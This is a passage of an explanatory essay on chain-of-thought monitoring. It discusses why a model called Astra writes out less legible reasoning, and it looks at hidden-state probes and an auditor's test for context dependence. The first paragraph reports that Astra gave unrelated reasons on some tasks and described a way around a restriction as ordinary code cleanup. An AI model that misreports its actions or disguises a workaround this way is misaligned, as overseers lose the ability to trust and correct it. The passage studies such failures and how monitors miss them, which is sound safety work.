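OpenAI attributes most of the decline to the first term. The second term includes the two kinds of task where Astra gave unrelated reasons, and a third where it described a way around a restriction as ordinary code cleanup. The third resembles context dependence in words, because the description looks innocent unless the reader knows about the restriction.

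One weakness of the split is that OpenAI often had to compare Astra at a high reasoning setting with Sol at a lower one to get chains of equal length, and the two models may not have been doing equivalent work. The first term also does not show why Astra's chains are shorter. Greater capability could be causing the missing text, so counting the two as separate shares of the difficulty would be a mistake.

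Looping could contribute by adding computation before each word, but that alone wouldn't make the hidden states depend more on context. Wang and Reid found that nearly the same lens worked for every loop in Huginn. The larger problem is that models may write out less of their reasoning before other ways to monitor it are ready. OpenAI says it is investigating hidden-state monitoring as one alternative, but the audits of Claude show that such tools are still immature. Many of the tools' failures came from the choice of layer, a vocabulary limited to single tokens, or reading too few positions.

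An auditor can test whether context dependence caused a particular failure. If a probe that works on simple questions fails in a long conversation, the auditor can train a new probe on examples from that conversation.

| Result | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|
| The new probe works there but not on the simple questions | The model encodes the information differently in the two contexts |
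| The new probe works in both | The first probe was poor, and a fixed reading is possible |
| The new probe fails too | The information is stored elsewhere, is absent, or needs a better tool |

Results from earlier experiments fall into more than one row. Yang and colleagues found that a model's truth directions when it was told to be honest were nearly opposite to those when it was told to lie, at least in later layers, which fits the first row. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe to work across many characters, and their result is closer to the second row. This suggests that better training can remove some apparent context dependence.

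Only OpenAI can run such a test freely on Astra, because outsiders don't have the model's hidden states. Outsiders often lack the written reasoning too. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought for comparison.
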